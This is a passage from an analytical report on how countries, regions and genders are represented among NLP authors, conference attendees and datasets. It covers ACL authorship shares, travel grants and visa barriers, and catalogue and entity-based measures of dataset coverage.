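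Abdalla and colleagues got firmer results for one year by checking authors by hand. They picked one author at random from each ACL 2022 paper, avoiding duplicates, and searched for the authors' CVs online. Of the 681 authors in the final sample, 30 percent worked for companies. Among the company authors whose location they could establish, 40 percent were in the United States, 32 percent in China and 5 percent in Britain. Companies employed 35 percent of the American authors and 31 percent of the Chinese ones, but 19 percent of the Europeans.

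Many university researchers also have ties to companies. Among professors with information online, 72 percent in the United States and 69 percent in China had received company funding, compared with 38 percent in Europe. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that culture or government policy may explain the difference.

The percentages also give a rough estimate of the share of ACL authors who worked in each country in 2022. If 30 percent of all authors worked for companies and 40 percent of those were American, then American company authors made up 12 percent of the total. This group was also 35 percent of American authors, so Americans made up about 34 percent of all authors. The same calculation gives about 31 percent for China, close to the American share.

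### ACL authors in 2024 and 2025

More recent figures come from Joanne (2025), in *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation*, a post on an internet forum about peer review. It gives the following shares for the conference:

- Of all authors in 2025, 51.0 percent were in China, 18.6 percent in the United States, 2.9 percent in Britain and 2.3 percent in India.
- Of first authors in 2024, 30.5 percent were in China and 29.5 percent in the United States.
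- Of first authors in 2025, 51.3 percent were in China and 14.0 percent in the United States.

A forum post is weak evidence for such a large change. The official proceedings, ACL's *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2025), have the same totals for submissions (8,360) and accepted papers (1,699 for the main conference and 1,392 for a second tier called Findings). But the organisers' messages don't break authors down by country, either there or in ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), which reports 12,148 submissions, 45 percent more than in 2025.

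The post doesn't specify how authors were assigned to countries, whether the method was the same in both years, or whether the shares cover submitted or accepted papers. Submitted papers seem more likely, because the post also counts authors who submitted two or more.

According to the post, submissions rose by 70 percent in 2025, so there were about 4,900 the year before. If the shares for both years cover submissions, those with a first author in China rose from about 1,500 to 4,300, while those with a first author in the United States fell from about 1,450 to 1,170. American submissions could have fallen by a fifth while the conference was growing so quickly, but a change in the counting method might explain the drop just as well.

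Other evidence supports the direction of the change. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of all AI publications in 2025 at 35.91 percent and the American share at 12.01 percent. In ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), the editors who run the society's shared reviewing system write that they hope to recruit more editors to represent China and India because so many submissions come from there. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that authors in China now outnumber American authors at ACL, but it is uncertain how much of that lead they gained in a single year.

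The next table shows the forum's figures as representation ratios relative to world population. Africa has about 19 percent of the world's people and China about 17 percent.

| Place | All authors, 2025 | Ratio, all authors, 2025 | Ratio, first authors, 2024 | Ratio, first authors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.6% | 4.7 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| United Kingdom | 2.9% | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 or less |
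| China | 51.0% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| India | 2.3% | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Africa | 10% at most | 0.5 at most | not given | not given |

Relative to population, the United States is more over-represented than China, although China has nearly three times as many authors. The twelve countries listed in the post, none of them African, account for 90 percent of authors. Even if every remaining author worked in Africa, the continent would have only half its proportional share. Africa's true share is probably far lower, given how few papers Rungta and colleagues found from Africa, South America and South-East Asia combined.

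Population is a suitable baseline for measuring whose societies have a voice in the research. A different baseline, such as each country's share of AI research, would be better for measuring whether ACL is equally open to people who already do such work. *Trajectories* attributes about 10 percent of AI publications in 2025 to researchers in India, which would give India a ratio of about 0.2 for all authors on that second baseline. A shortage of AI researchers therefore can't be the only reason for India's small share of ACL authors.

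Author order is also informative, because the first author has usually done most of the work. Americans made up a larger share of all authors than of first authors, so they often appear as co-authors on papers led from elsewhere. India's share of first authors was twice its share of all authors, probably because papers led from India have smaller teams or more co-authors abroad.

### Women, regions and research on fairness

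In 2020 Mohammad estimated that about 29 percent of NLP authors were women. ACL's membership figures for 2017 were 24 percent women, 70 percent men and 6 percent unknown. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, cites both numbers and argues that overall totals obscure how under-represented researchers cluster in work on fairness and remain rare in the rest of the field.

Tint searched the Anthology's author pages for 15 keywords. Three were about fairness ("bias", "fairness" and "ethics"), and the other 12 were topics such as machine translation and speech recognition. For each keyword, Tint took the 50 top-ranked authors in the search results and looked up their gender and the continent where they worked. Women made up 34 percent of the 150 fairness authors and 18 percent of the 600 others.

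That is a large difference, but it describes the authors whom a search engine ranked highest, not everyone in each field. The word "bias" also has technical meanings in machine learning that are unrelated to fairness. A higher proportion of women in the fairness group doesn't mean that most women work on fairness. Tint's sample had about 51 women in that group and about 108 in the other, because the other group was four times as large.

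The geographic results fit the argument less well. North Americans made up 48 percent of the fairness authors and 40 percent of the others, while researchers in Asia made up 10 percent and 27 percent. Tint acknowledges that this makes fairness research less diverse in one sense, but points out that it covered more continents. All the researchers in Oceania were in the fairness group, as was one of the only two in Africa. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, since random assignment would put at least one of them in the fairness group 36 percent of the time. It may be more important that only two of the 750 researchers were in Africa.

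If fairness researchers work mostly in North America, they may be more likely to study the groups and harms they see around them. Tint did not test this. Tint lists self-selection, role models and a more welcoming atmosphere among the plausible causes of the gender gap, and says they need more research. Tint also suggests that a lack of data and models in a researcher's own language can make ordinary NLP research nearly impossible and lead that person to work on linguistic diversity instead.

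As background, Tint reports that 55 percent of authors in ACL's 2017 data were from the Americas, 19 percent from Europe, Africa or the Middle East, and 23 percent from Asia or Oceania. But just before that, the paper describes the same data as statistics on ACL's members. The two groups differ, because many members publish nothing in a given year and many authors may not be members. If the figures came from attendance at the 2017 conference, which took place in Vancouver, they would probably overstate the share from the Americas. Either way, they are not a baseline for measuring the rise of authors in China.

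### Nationality, migration and whom the work serves

These counts assign authors to countries by the location of their employer or university. A Nigerian who moves to Edinburgh for a doctorate is counted as a British author, and as a Nigerian one again after taking a job in Lagos. An engineer at an American company's laboratory in Beijing is counted as an author in China. Tint used current institutions instead of birthplaces partly because birthplaces are much harder to find, and partly because a university's location affects which projects and funds are available. This choice suits the study of where research money goes, but it is a poor way to estimate how many NLP researchers grew up speaking Nigerian English, since the low count for Africa leaves out every African who works abroad.

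Researchers also study languages spoken far from where they work. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) counts 519 affiliations in Saudi Arabia, 463 in the United States, 266 in Egypt and 212 in Britain. By this count, the United States contributes more to Arabic NLP than Egypt, the most populous Arabic-speaking country. The survey had country data for only 36.1 percent of papers, so Iraq, Sudan and Yemen may be under-counted, according to the survey.

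Location still has some influence on what researchers study. In the Tibetan survey, authors outside China wrote mostly about Old or Classical Tibetan and Buddhist texts. Authors in China produced all the work on machine translation and question answering, which living speakers are more likely to use. The affiliations don't show how many of those authors speak Tibetan, or whether Tibetans use the tools they built.

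## Who can attend: venues, visas and fees

Author counts don't show who attended a conference. A lecturer in Lagos with a paper at ACL counts as a Nigerian author whether she travels, presents by video or leaves the talk to a co-author in another country. But under ACL (2026) rules, organisers drop a main-conference paper from the proceedings unless one of its authors registers to present it, so she can lose the publication if nobody pays the fee.

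### Whether a venue draws authors from nearby

Przybyła and Shardlow (2022), in *Using NLP to quantify the environmental cost and diversity benefits*, tested whether conferences attract researchers from the surrounding region. They used 60,572 ACL Anthology papers from 1965 to 2020. For each paper, their software identified the first author's institution from an email domain and the location from the first place name after the author's surname. If it found no place name, they used the most common location for that email domain. The one-way distance from the author's location to the venue averaged 4,988 km across the 51,116 papers with both locations.

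The researchers compared these distances with what they would expect if authors chose events at random. Trips of a few hundred kilometres were much more common than expected, and trips of about 10,000 km were much rarer. Most of the countries whose authors stayed closest to home, such as Serbia, the Philippines and Bulgaria, had relatively low incomes. Authors in the Middle East, mostly in wealthy countries, travelled furthest.

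That pattern is consistent with cost keeping poorer researchers near home. But the data include small national meetings, such as the French conference TALN, which attract local authors partly because of their language and subject. The comparison may exaggerate how many new authors ACL would gain by meeting in their region.

To measure how widely an event's authors were spread, Przybyła and Shardlow used

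D = 1 − G

where G is the Gini coefficient of papers per country. D is 0 if one country supplies every paper and 1 if all countries supply equally many. For the whole collection it was only 0.11, because half the papers came from the United States, China and Germany. The yearly figure rose for decades, then fell after 2013. The researchers offer no explanation, but growth in China's output could have contributed, since D falls when papers concentrate in any country.

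Events with longer average journeys tended to have more diverse authors, but there were large exceptions. LREC, a conference on language resources that usually meets around the Mediterranean, had by far the highest diversity among events with short journeys. ACL's meetings in Sydney, Singapore and Melbourne had very long journeys but not much diversity. An event's size also affects its score. If D covers all 135 countries in the data, ten papers from ten different countries score only 0.07, so a small workshop can't score high however open it is.

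Many in-person events had more diverse authors than the Anthology's journals, which involve no travel. This is weak evidence about virtual conferences, because journals differ from conferences in much more than travel. Przybyła and Shardlow left out the pandemic's online conferences because authors often didn't know the format when they submitted.

Travel also produces carbon emissions, which the researchers estimate at about 0.8 to 1.2 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per paper. The total for 2018 exceeded 6,000 tonnes, partly because ACL met in Melbourne and LREC in Miyazaki, Japan, far from most of their usual participants. Because authors preferred nearby events, emissions over the whole period were 27 percent lower than if they had chosen events at random. Holding a conference in a distant region therefore adds emissions, but it increases diversity only if people from that region attend.

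None of these data cover people who never submitted. If a researcher in Accra decided not to submit because ACL would be in Melbourne, the Anthology has no record of that decision. The study also assumes that every first author travelled. Submission records from before and after a conference moved to a new region would be better evidence, especially alongside a survey of local researchers who didn't submit.

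### Conferences in new regions

Przybyła and Shardlow had no African events to study. The first ACL conference in Africa was the 2026 meeting of EACL, the conference of ACL's European chapter, in Morocco. In *Reflections on the EACL 2026 D&I Grants*, its diversity chairs, Baez Santamaría, Claus and colleagues (2026), report that the location motivated African students and researchers to submit papers, and that African participation was the highest at any ACL chapter's conference. They don't give the number of African participants or a figure for earlier years, so the size of the effect is unknown.

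The chairs would also like ACL to have an African chapter, like the ones it has for Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region. An African chapter could hold conferences in Africa regularly, instead of relying on other regions' chapters to hold theirs there.

For now, researchers on African languages often meet at AfricaNLP, a workshop attached to larger conferences. Local groups can make a visiting conference more useful if they plan early. When the North American chapter met in Mexico in 2024, the organisers of a Latin American workshop and a Mexican summer school worked with the diversity chairs to support many students from the region. In Morocco, an Arabic NLP school did the same. Baez Santamaría and colleagues think similar contact from AfricaNLP would have brought local researchers more support.

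### Fees and travel grants

According to EMNLP's *Registration Information*, presenting authors at the 2026 conference in Budapest paid $550 as students, $850 as academics and $1,150 if they worked in industry. Attendees also need ACL membership, which costs $50 for students and $100 for others. The lecturer from Lagos would need $950 before paying for a flight, a hotel or a visa. That is about 16 percent of a $6,000 monthly salary, but nearly twice a $500 one. In-person fees depend on the attendee's occupation, not their country, so she pays the same as a lecturer in Zurich.

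Organisers have limited room to cut the price. ACL put the cost of food and drink alone at more than $800 for some attendees of its 2026 conference in San Diego, and it already subsidises students and academics. It also offers travel grants, but very few. For its 2025 conference in Vienna, ACL (2025) received 334 applications and gave 22 people about $1,100 each, $24,000 in total, to attend in person. Another 22 people received free or discounted virtual registration.

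About 240 people applied for EACL grants in 2026, and 26 received one. Some others turned down a grant, mainly because it wouldn't cover enough of their costs. The chairs gave priority to authors at the main conference, and their percentages imply that about 18 percent of those applicants received a grant, compared with 6 or 7 percent of applicants with workshop papers. Yet about half of the workshop applicants were from developing countries, compared with 36 percent of the main-conference applicants. The chairs' definition of a developing country includes China, so these figures are weak evidence about the poorest countries.

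Applicants also needed money in advance, because ACL reimbursed travel only after the 2026 conference. If a recipient couldn't get a visa, the grant could cover only virtual registration. Grant decisions were due at the end of May, and the conference began on July 2. Since a US visa could take four months, the lecturer would have had to apply for one long before she knew whether she had a grant.

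The deadlines also conflicted. The grant instructions told people who wanted a fee waiver not to register until they heard back, but main-conference authors had to register their papers by May 11. A separate registration notice allowed applicants to register first and state that they had applied for a subsidy, but this system works best for people with savings or an employer that can lend them the money. Baez Santamaría and colleagues say the EACL grants are a supplement for people who have some other support.

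### Visas

For San Diego, ACL told foreign participants who couldn't enter without a visa to apply for a B-1 visitor visa, which normally requires an interview and a non-refundable fee of about $185. But the US State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2026) lists 38 countries, including Nigeria and 25 others in Africa, whose nationals lost access to new visitor visas on January 1. The main exceptions were for people who already had a valid visa, held a second passport from an unaffected country or were permanent US residents. Officials could also exempt individuals in the national interest. Without an exemption, the lecturer could not have attended even with a full grant.

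People from some other countries could still apply, but they had to leave a large deposit. Boston University's *B-1 Visa Bond Pilot Program Expanded Again* (2026) reports that from April, nationals of 50 countries, including Ethiopia, had to post a bond of $5,000, $10,000 or $15,000. The State Department's *Countries Subject to Visa Bonds* (2026) now lists amounts of $10,000 to $20,000. A friend or employer may pay the bond, and the government returns the money if the visitor leaves on time and keeps to the visa's terms. ACL's 2025 budget for in-person diversity grants would have covered only four of the smallest bonds.

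No one knows how many NLP researchers have missed conferences because of visas. Nwosu (2026) reports in *For African tech talents, the road to America is getting narrower* that the United States is issuing fewer visas in the major categories and that Africa is especially affected, but this covers all travellers, not just researchers. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that also publishes NLP papers, cited participants' visa difficulties when it added a second site in 2025, but gave no number. Its *Visa Information 2026* lists incomplete applications as a common reason for past refusals. Better advice can help prevent those refusals, but it can't help applicants when visa issuance is suspended.

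ACL appointed two visa chairs for 2026 and let authors submit in October 2025, three months before the main round, so that they could get invitation letters sooner. In the October round, 1,630 submissions named ACL as their preferred venue, but some authors may have submitted early because their papers were ready rather than because they needed more time for a visa.

Moving a conference at short notice is harder. The Middle East Studies Association's *Advisory on Travel Ban and Annual Meeting Accommodations* (2025) explains that a binding venue contract prevented the society from moving its meeting online after the United States announced a travel ban, and that a fully hybrid meeting was too expensive.

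ACL had likewise booked San Diego years ahead, before its conferences grew so large. The venue could take 3,500 people a day, while more than 5,000 had attended in Vienna. One presenting author per paper and employees of sponsors such as Meta and Baidu could register from April 21. Everyone else, including co-authors, had to wait until May 12.

### Several sites at once

A conference with sites in several countries gives people another option if one government refuses them entry. In 2025 NeurIPS met in San Diego and Mexico City, but the *Mexico City Satellite Conference* had room for only about 500 people and 240 posters. The 2026 conference is divided between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. The lecturer could avoid the American rules by going to Sydney or Paris, but she would still need an Australian or French visa.

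An author might not get the site she needs. NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one place per accepted paper but not the author's choice of city. If a site fills up, NeurIPS allocates places partly at random, taking necessity and preference into account, and authors can't change sites afterwards. It also warns workshop authors that if they wait for acceptance before applying for a visa, they will very likely not have a visa decision before the conference. It advises them to buy an in-person registration first, which they need for an invitation letter, and offers a later cancellation deadline to those who apply early.

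NeurIPS (2026) split its workshops between Sydney (48), Paris (28) and Atlanta (26), so each participant has fewer to choose from in person. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Affinity Events* (Cintas, Sahni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the conference's first Africa in AI workshop, which meets only in Atlanta. The United States suspended visitor visas for nationals of 26 African countries, although NeurIPS will support streaming. GlobalSouthAI, a similar event for researchers with limited resources, meets in Sydney and Paris.

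All three cities are in rich countries. NeurIPS's *Future Meetings* gives Europe for 2027 and the western United States for 2028.

### Presenting remotely

Presenting remotely requires no visa or flight. At ACL 2026, 752 of the 2,296 main-conference papers, about a third, were due to be presented virtually. The proceedings don't give the reasons, so the figure doesn't show how many people stayed away because of visas or costs.

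Presenting remotely is sometimes cheaper than presenting in person. According to ACL's *2025 EMNLP Conference Registration*, the fee for presenting a paper was $100 online and $200 in person, on top of registration. SIGDIAL, a smaller conference on dialogue systems, allowed remote presentation in 2026 only in cases such as a visa refusal, and charged the same as for attending in person. ACL also offers help with registration, internet access and childcare. But ACL's *Call for Virtual Registration Subsidies* covered only people who weren't registering a paper, so authors had to seek a waiver through the main grant programme.

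The usual objection to remote presentation is that presenters miss the conversations that lead to collaborations and jobs. Przybyła and Shardlow cite two relevant studies. Raby and Madden (2021) found that the main deterrent to attending online was the expectation of fewer social opportunities, not a poorer academic programme, but this doesn't show whether attending online affects people's later careers. Chalvatzis and Ormosi (2020) found that economics papers presented further from home received more citations. However, the study didn't compare travellers with remote presenters, and researchers who can pay for long flights may also have better-known employers or stronger papers.

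The timetable affects how much contact remote presenters get. ACL scheduled its 2026 virtual sessions to suit Europe and Asia, with the virtual keynote listed at 1 a.m. in San Diego and virtual presentations after it. That was 9 a.m. in Lagos and 4 p.m. in Beijing, but 5 a.m. in São Paulo. Most people at the venue would have been asleep, so remote presenters probably spoke mainly to one another.

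## Which countries NLP datasets represent

Researchers have to examine the datasets themselves to learn which countries they represent, because counts of authors and attendees don't show this. Some researchers note which countries are mentioned in the papers that introduce the datasets. Others search the data for people, places and organisations and match them to countries. Both methods suit datasets that have been packaged and described, but the web text used to train chatbots needs different methods.

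### A catalogue of dataset papers

*AtlasNLP* is a catalogue of datasets compiled from research papers. It started with 119,963 ACL Anthology records from 1952 to 2025 and kept the 71,847 that had abstracts. A language model then selected 20,277 candidate papers by checking whether each title and abstract supported the statement "This paper proposes a dataset". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, extracted each dataset's name, task, languages and countries from the papers, with short quotations as evidence. The extraction succeeded for 18,035 papers.

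The researchers checked 400 of these results by hand and judged 187 of the country assignments wrong. For example, the model had assigned the United States to a dialogue dataset because its creators worked at the University of Pittsburgh, although the paper described the participants only as native English speakers. The researchers tightened the rules and ran a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, over all 18,035 papers. This removed about 4,600 records, mostly for papers that had only reused an existing dataset. The final catalogue has one record for each of the 13,462 papers that introduced, extended or compiled a dataset.

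Each record in the catalogue lists producer countries and represented countries separately. Producer countries are where the authors' institutions are based. Listing a represented country requires evidence about the data, which is graded as explicit or inferred. The evidence is explicit if the paper directly connects the country to the dataset's content, participants, sources or target population. It is inferred if the connection is indirect but specific, as when a dataset is in Egyptian Arabic. The label "English" alone isn't enough for either grade.

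Only 2,447 records, or 18.2 percent, explicitly name a country that the dataset represents. Including inferred countries raises the share to 26 percent. *AtlasNLP* attributes the remaining gaps mainly to poor documentation, but its own checks against a smaller, separately curated collection suggest that the software also missed many countries. Of the 181 matched datasets with an explicit country in the curated collection, only 87 had one in the catalogue. Of the countries the catalogue did name, 94.7 percent were correct.

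In the sample of 400, human reviewers found no supported country for 98 of the 287 records that qualified as dataset papers, about a third. If they found one for all the others, the true share with some evidence of a country would be about two-thirds, far above 26 percent. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that a dataset represents the countries listed, but weak evidence that a country has no data.

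### Which countries appear in the catalogue

The 2,447 records produce 4,421 links between a dataset and a country, because a record that covers several countries counts once for each. The United States, China, India, Britain and Germany together have 36.4 percent of the links. Of the 197 countries on the researchers' list, 39 have no links and 121 have ten or fewer.

The table converts some of these counts into representation ratios. The count for Nigeria comes from a slightly smaller set of records and may be a little low.

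| Country | Links | Share of links | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 631 | 14.3% | 4% | 3.6 |
| Egypt | 58 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.9 |
| China | 368 | 8.3% | 17% | 0.5 |
| India | 233 | 5.3% | 18% | 0.3 |
| Nigeria | 37 | 0.8% | 3% | 0.3 |

India ranks third in the raw count, but the United States has about twelve times India's representation relative to population. China's ratio is 0.5 in the catalogue but 3.0 among ACL authors in 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and the catalogue includes decades when few NLP papers came from China. A Chinese-language dataset is also assigned an explicit country only if its paper gives evidence beyond the language, so the catalogue may undercount China.

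A country may have datasets for some tasks and none for others. The catalogue sorts records into 30 task categories, such as machine translation and question answering, and 79.2 percent of the possible country-task pairs are empty. This figure partly reflects the limited number of links. There are 5,910 pairs and only 4,421 links, so at least a quarter of the pairs would be empty even if researchers had spread their work as evenly as possible.

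American data cover 27 of the 30 task categories, Egyptian data cover 15, and Belgium's 26 records cover only seven. Of the Belgian records, 81 percent belong to the country's three most common tasks. A developer who wants to test a question-answering system on Belgian users might find nothing suitable, even though Belgium has more records than most countries.

### Who makes the data about a country

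The catalogue can also show whether the institutions that produce data about a country are in that country. *AtlasNLP* uses two measures:

content self-representation = records about a country with at least one producer there ÷ all records about that country

producer self-representation = a producer country's links to itself ÷ all its links to represented countries

For the second measure, the researchers pair each country that produced a record's dataset with each country the dataset represents. If teams in Britain and Kenya build a dataset about Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, its record yields six pairs, three for each producer. Only one of the six, Kenya with Kenya, pairs a country with itself.

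| Country | Records about it | Content self-representation | Producer self-representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 364 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| United States | 620 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| India | 227 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Nigeria | 37 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Egypt | 55 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Nigerian institutions took part in only 8 of the 37 records about Nigeria, and Egyptian institutions in 6 of the 55 about Egypt. One record about Nigeria, AfriSpeech-Dialog, contains English dialogue from Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, but its only listed producer country is the United States. Of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, 39 had a content score below 0.5, so institutions elsewhere made most of the data about them.

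Authorship and representation can diverge widely, as the American figures show. About 40 percent of the records about the United States had no American institution as a producer, so a field with fewer American authors could still keep producing data about the United States. The United States scores low on the second measure partly because of large international datasets. If an American team builds a dataset covering 20 countries, it adds 20 pairs, and at most one of them is about the United States.

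Local researchers who took no part in a project had no say in which questions it included or which answers counted as correct. Still, producing a dataset abroad isn't necessarily a fault, and some of the authors may be Nigerians working there.

### Mapping the names in a dataset

The other method needs no documentation. Faisal and colleagues look for named entities, meaning the people, places and organisations that a text mentions, and match each one to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts connected with Wikipedia. They use the entry to link each entity to countries: the country a place lies in, the country where an organisation is located or headquartered, and a person's countries of birth, death and citizenship.

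In the sentence "Einstein was a German physicist", the software recognises "Einstein" as a name and links it to Albert Einstein's entry. Einstein was born in Ulm and died in Princeton, so the sentence counts towards both Germany and the United States. Nicolaus Copernicus was a citizen of the Kingdom of Poland, which the method doesn't match to any modern country, but he was born and died in towns that are now in Poland, so he counts only towards Poland.

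These rules can inflate the totals of countries that attract migrants. The novelist Chinua Achebe was born in Nigeria and died in Boston, so a Nigerian text about him would also count towards the United States. The rules also miss text that contains no names. If a customer in Lagos writes only that she is stuck in a go-slow (a traffic jam), her message counts towards no country.

Faisal and colleagues compared four datasets for training and testing question-answering systems. The in-country share is the percentage of named entities that belong to countries where English is widely spoken. For the two multilingual datasets, the figures cover only the English part.

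| Dataset | Origin of the questions | In-country share | Countries never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 80% | 49 |
| SQuAD | Annotators shown a passage | 63% | 93 |
| TyDi-QA | Annotators, using Wikipedia | 57% | 113 |
| MLQA | Annotators, using Wikipedia | 53% | 80 |

Natural Questions does best on both measures, and Faisal and colleagues call it an exemplar of a representative dataset. Its size helps, because 307,000 questions will mention more countries than a few thousand. But size isn't the only factor, since MLQA mentions more countries than SQuAD with less than a tenth as many questions.

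An English dataset that mentioned only American people and places would have an in-country share of 100 percent, so Faisal and colleagues also compare the number of entities from each English-speaking country with its number of speakers. India ranks third in Natural Questions but seventh in SQuAD, and Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa are under-represented in all four datasets.

MasakhaNER is a collection of texts in African languages, gathered from local sources so that the data would suit local speakers. More than 80 percent of the entities in its Dholuo section belong to Kenya, but only about 17 percent of those in its Swahili section belong to Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Rwanda, where most Swahili speakers live. The United States and western Europe are over-represented, and 156 countries and territories don't appear.

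So a text can come from a local source, in the local language, and still be mostly about somewhere else. But 17 percent may be too low. Wikidata probably covers African people and places less thoroughly than Western ones, and the software can't count a local politician towards Kenya if it can't find their entry. The software also performs poorly in African languages. Faisal and colleagues ran it on the Swahili text with and without human labels marking each name. The two runs gave the same top answer only about 30 percent of the time, yet their in-country shares were close, at 15.3 and 16.9 percent. Errors in individual links may largely cancel out in the totals, but a bias in Wikidata would remain because it affects both runs.

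One experiment links the places in training data to the quality of a system's answers. Faisal and colleagues compared two systems that answer questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. One was trained on questions written in Telugu, and the other on SQuAD and machine translations of it. The scores below measure how closely each system's answers matched the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect match.

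| Training data | Questions naming European entities | Questions naming Asian entities |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written in Telugu | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| SQuAD and translations | 63.7 | 45.9 |

The system trained on translations scored 32 points lower on the Asian questions and 14 points lower on the European ones. Training data translated into Telugu can miss the subjects that Telugu speakers ask about. The pattern did not hold in Indonesian, where performance varied less between regions for the system trained on translations, or in English, where the two kinds of training data gave similar variation. Some regions also had very few test questions.

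### Wealth and coverage

Rich countries tend to have more data, but the strength of this link depends on whether "rich" means a large economy or a high income per person. Faisal and colleagues built statistical models to predict how often a dataset mentions each country. They scored each model by how much of the variation between countries it explained, testing it on countries not used to fit it.

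Total economic output (GDP) was the best single predictor, explaining 51 to 56 percent of the variation in the four question-answering datasets. Population explained 27 to 40 percent, and GDP per person only 13 to 18 percent. Combining GDP with distance from the countries where the language is spoken raised the share explained slightly, to between 55 and 58 percent. Adding population as well lowered that share for three datasets and left it unchanged for Natural Questions.

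Economic size therefore seems to matter more than how well off the average person is. A small, wealthy country such as Luxembourg has fewer companies and events to write about than China. Blasi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the number of NLP papers on each language.

In *AtlasNLP*, by contrast, income level does seem to matter. The median high-income country has far more records than the median country in any other income group. Countries with more universities also have more records, with a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. Neither comparison adjusts for population, and large countries generally have more of most things, including universities, so the correlation may overstate the importance of research capacity.

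Datasets may also favour large economies because people want to know about them. Faisal and colleagues acknowledge that Western culture and politics have effects worldwide, so people everywhere may ask about them. A purely Nigerian dataset, for example, would miss a Nigerian's search for an English football score. This is a reasonable argument for including some American and British content, but it doesn't explain why data meant for English speakers in general should contain almost nothing about Kenya.

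### The English records with no country

According to *AtlasNLP*, the United States, Britain and India account for about half of the country links in English records. This finding covers only records with an explicit country, which most English records lack. English appears in 70.7 percent of the records with no country and 49.9 percent of those with one. That works out to about 7,000 English records without a country and 1,200 with one, so the finding describes at most 15 percent of the English datasets in the catalogue.

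The missing countries could change the results substantially. Assuming each of the 7,000 records without a listed country represents one country, the US representation ratio would fall from 3.6 to 1.4 if none were American, rise to 9 if half were, and rise to about 17 if all were. The catalogue doesn't contain enough information to determine which figure is closest to the truth.

Hate speech datasets give some indication of which countries NLP data comes from, because researchers can find out where many of the writers live. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) surveyed 75 such datasets in eight languages. Most of the data came from Twitter, where some users attach coordinates to their posts or give a location in their profiles. The researchers used this information to identify the user's country for 50,116 tweets from nine English datasets.

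Most authors in these datasets were in the United States or Britain. Both countries were heavily over-represented relative to their shares of English speakers and of English-speaking Facebook and Instagram users, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were under-represented. The datasets' creators almost never mentioned a focus on any country. In this one area of NLP, then, English data of unstated origin lean towards the United States and Britain.

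Tonneau and colleagues also avoid a weakness of the entity method, which records the places people write about rather than where they live. The 80 percent in-country share of Natural Questions therefore doesn't show how many of the searches came from Nigeria or India.

Locating authors also has problems. The 50,116 tweets were 8 percent of the posts in the English datasets, and people may share their locations more readily in some countries than in others. Some users also give false locations. The three methods make different kinds of mistakes, but all of them put India below its proportional share.

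Part of the skew comes from who uses Twitter. Country shares in the English hate speech datasets correlated at 0.99 with country shares among all English-language Twitter users. The correlation was only 0.21 for Arabic and 0.43 for Spanish, mainly because researchers had targeted particular countries. Jordan, for example, dominates the Arabic data because researchers sought out users there for the largest dataset. More than 60 percent of the Arabic and Spanish datasets had documentation showing that the annotators came from at least some of the same places as the posts. None of the English datasets gave the origins of both annotators and posts.

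The country matters for this task because the same word can be harmless in one place and abusive in another. Tonneau and colleagues cite a short form of "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain. A filter trained on British posts might delete ordinary messages from Karachi and miss abuse of the Fulani, an ethnic group often targeted in Nigeria. The study does not measure how often either error happens.

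### Which datasets researchers use

A catalogue record doesn't show how large a dataset is or how widely it is used. Suppose a task has one American and one Nigerian dataset, and 990 papers use the American one while 10 use the Nigerian one. Each country has half of the records, but 99 percent of the papers use American data.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured dataset use directly with data from Papers With Code, a website where researchers and automated searches recorded which papers used which datasets. Koch and colleagues could identify the institution of the dataset's last author for 43,140 uses. Twelve institutions, most of them Western, had introduced the datasets involved in more than half of these uses.

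The figure covers all of machine learning, including image recognition. Between 2015 and 2020, research on the typical task became concentrated on fewer datasets, but less so in NLP. NLP researchers also borrowed datasets from other tasks less often. In the median NLP task community, borrowed datasets made up 27.4 percent of dataset use, compared with 71.9 percent in computer vision. The twelve institutions' share of NLP alone could therefore be smaller.

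In an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch suggests that new datasets often go unused because researchers may need results on a widely recognised one for others to take their paper seriously, even when they know of a dataset that fits their problem better. Koch also says that most of the leading institutions owe their position to one or two very popular datasets. If a lecturer in Lagos publishes a test of Nigerian English, the catalogue gains a record, but other researchers may still report only SQuAD scores.

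### Changes since 2013

*AtlasNLP* makes no claims about trends, because its software found datasets more reliably in some years than in others. The best evidence on change comes from *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which traced nearly 4,000 public datasets by hand. Of these, 3,717 were text datasets, mainly post-training data. For each dataset, the researchers recorded which organisations released it and the country where each is headquartered.

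Organisations in North America and Europe made 93 percent of the text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. African and South American organisations together made less than 0.2 percent. Those two continents have about a quarter of the world's people, so their share of the text is less than a hundredth of their share of the population. Speech data were less lopsided, with 61 percent of the hours from North America and Europe and 39 percent from Asia. Most of the Asian hours came from one collection of YouTube recordings.

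The number of countries with at least one dataset maker has risen every year since 2013. The Gini coefficient, which measures how concentrated the data are, has not changed significantly for text, speech or video, and for text it is 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. The number of countries can rise without reducing concentration because a country is counted from its first dataset, however small. For example, ten new countries might release one dataset each while American organisations release a hundred.

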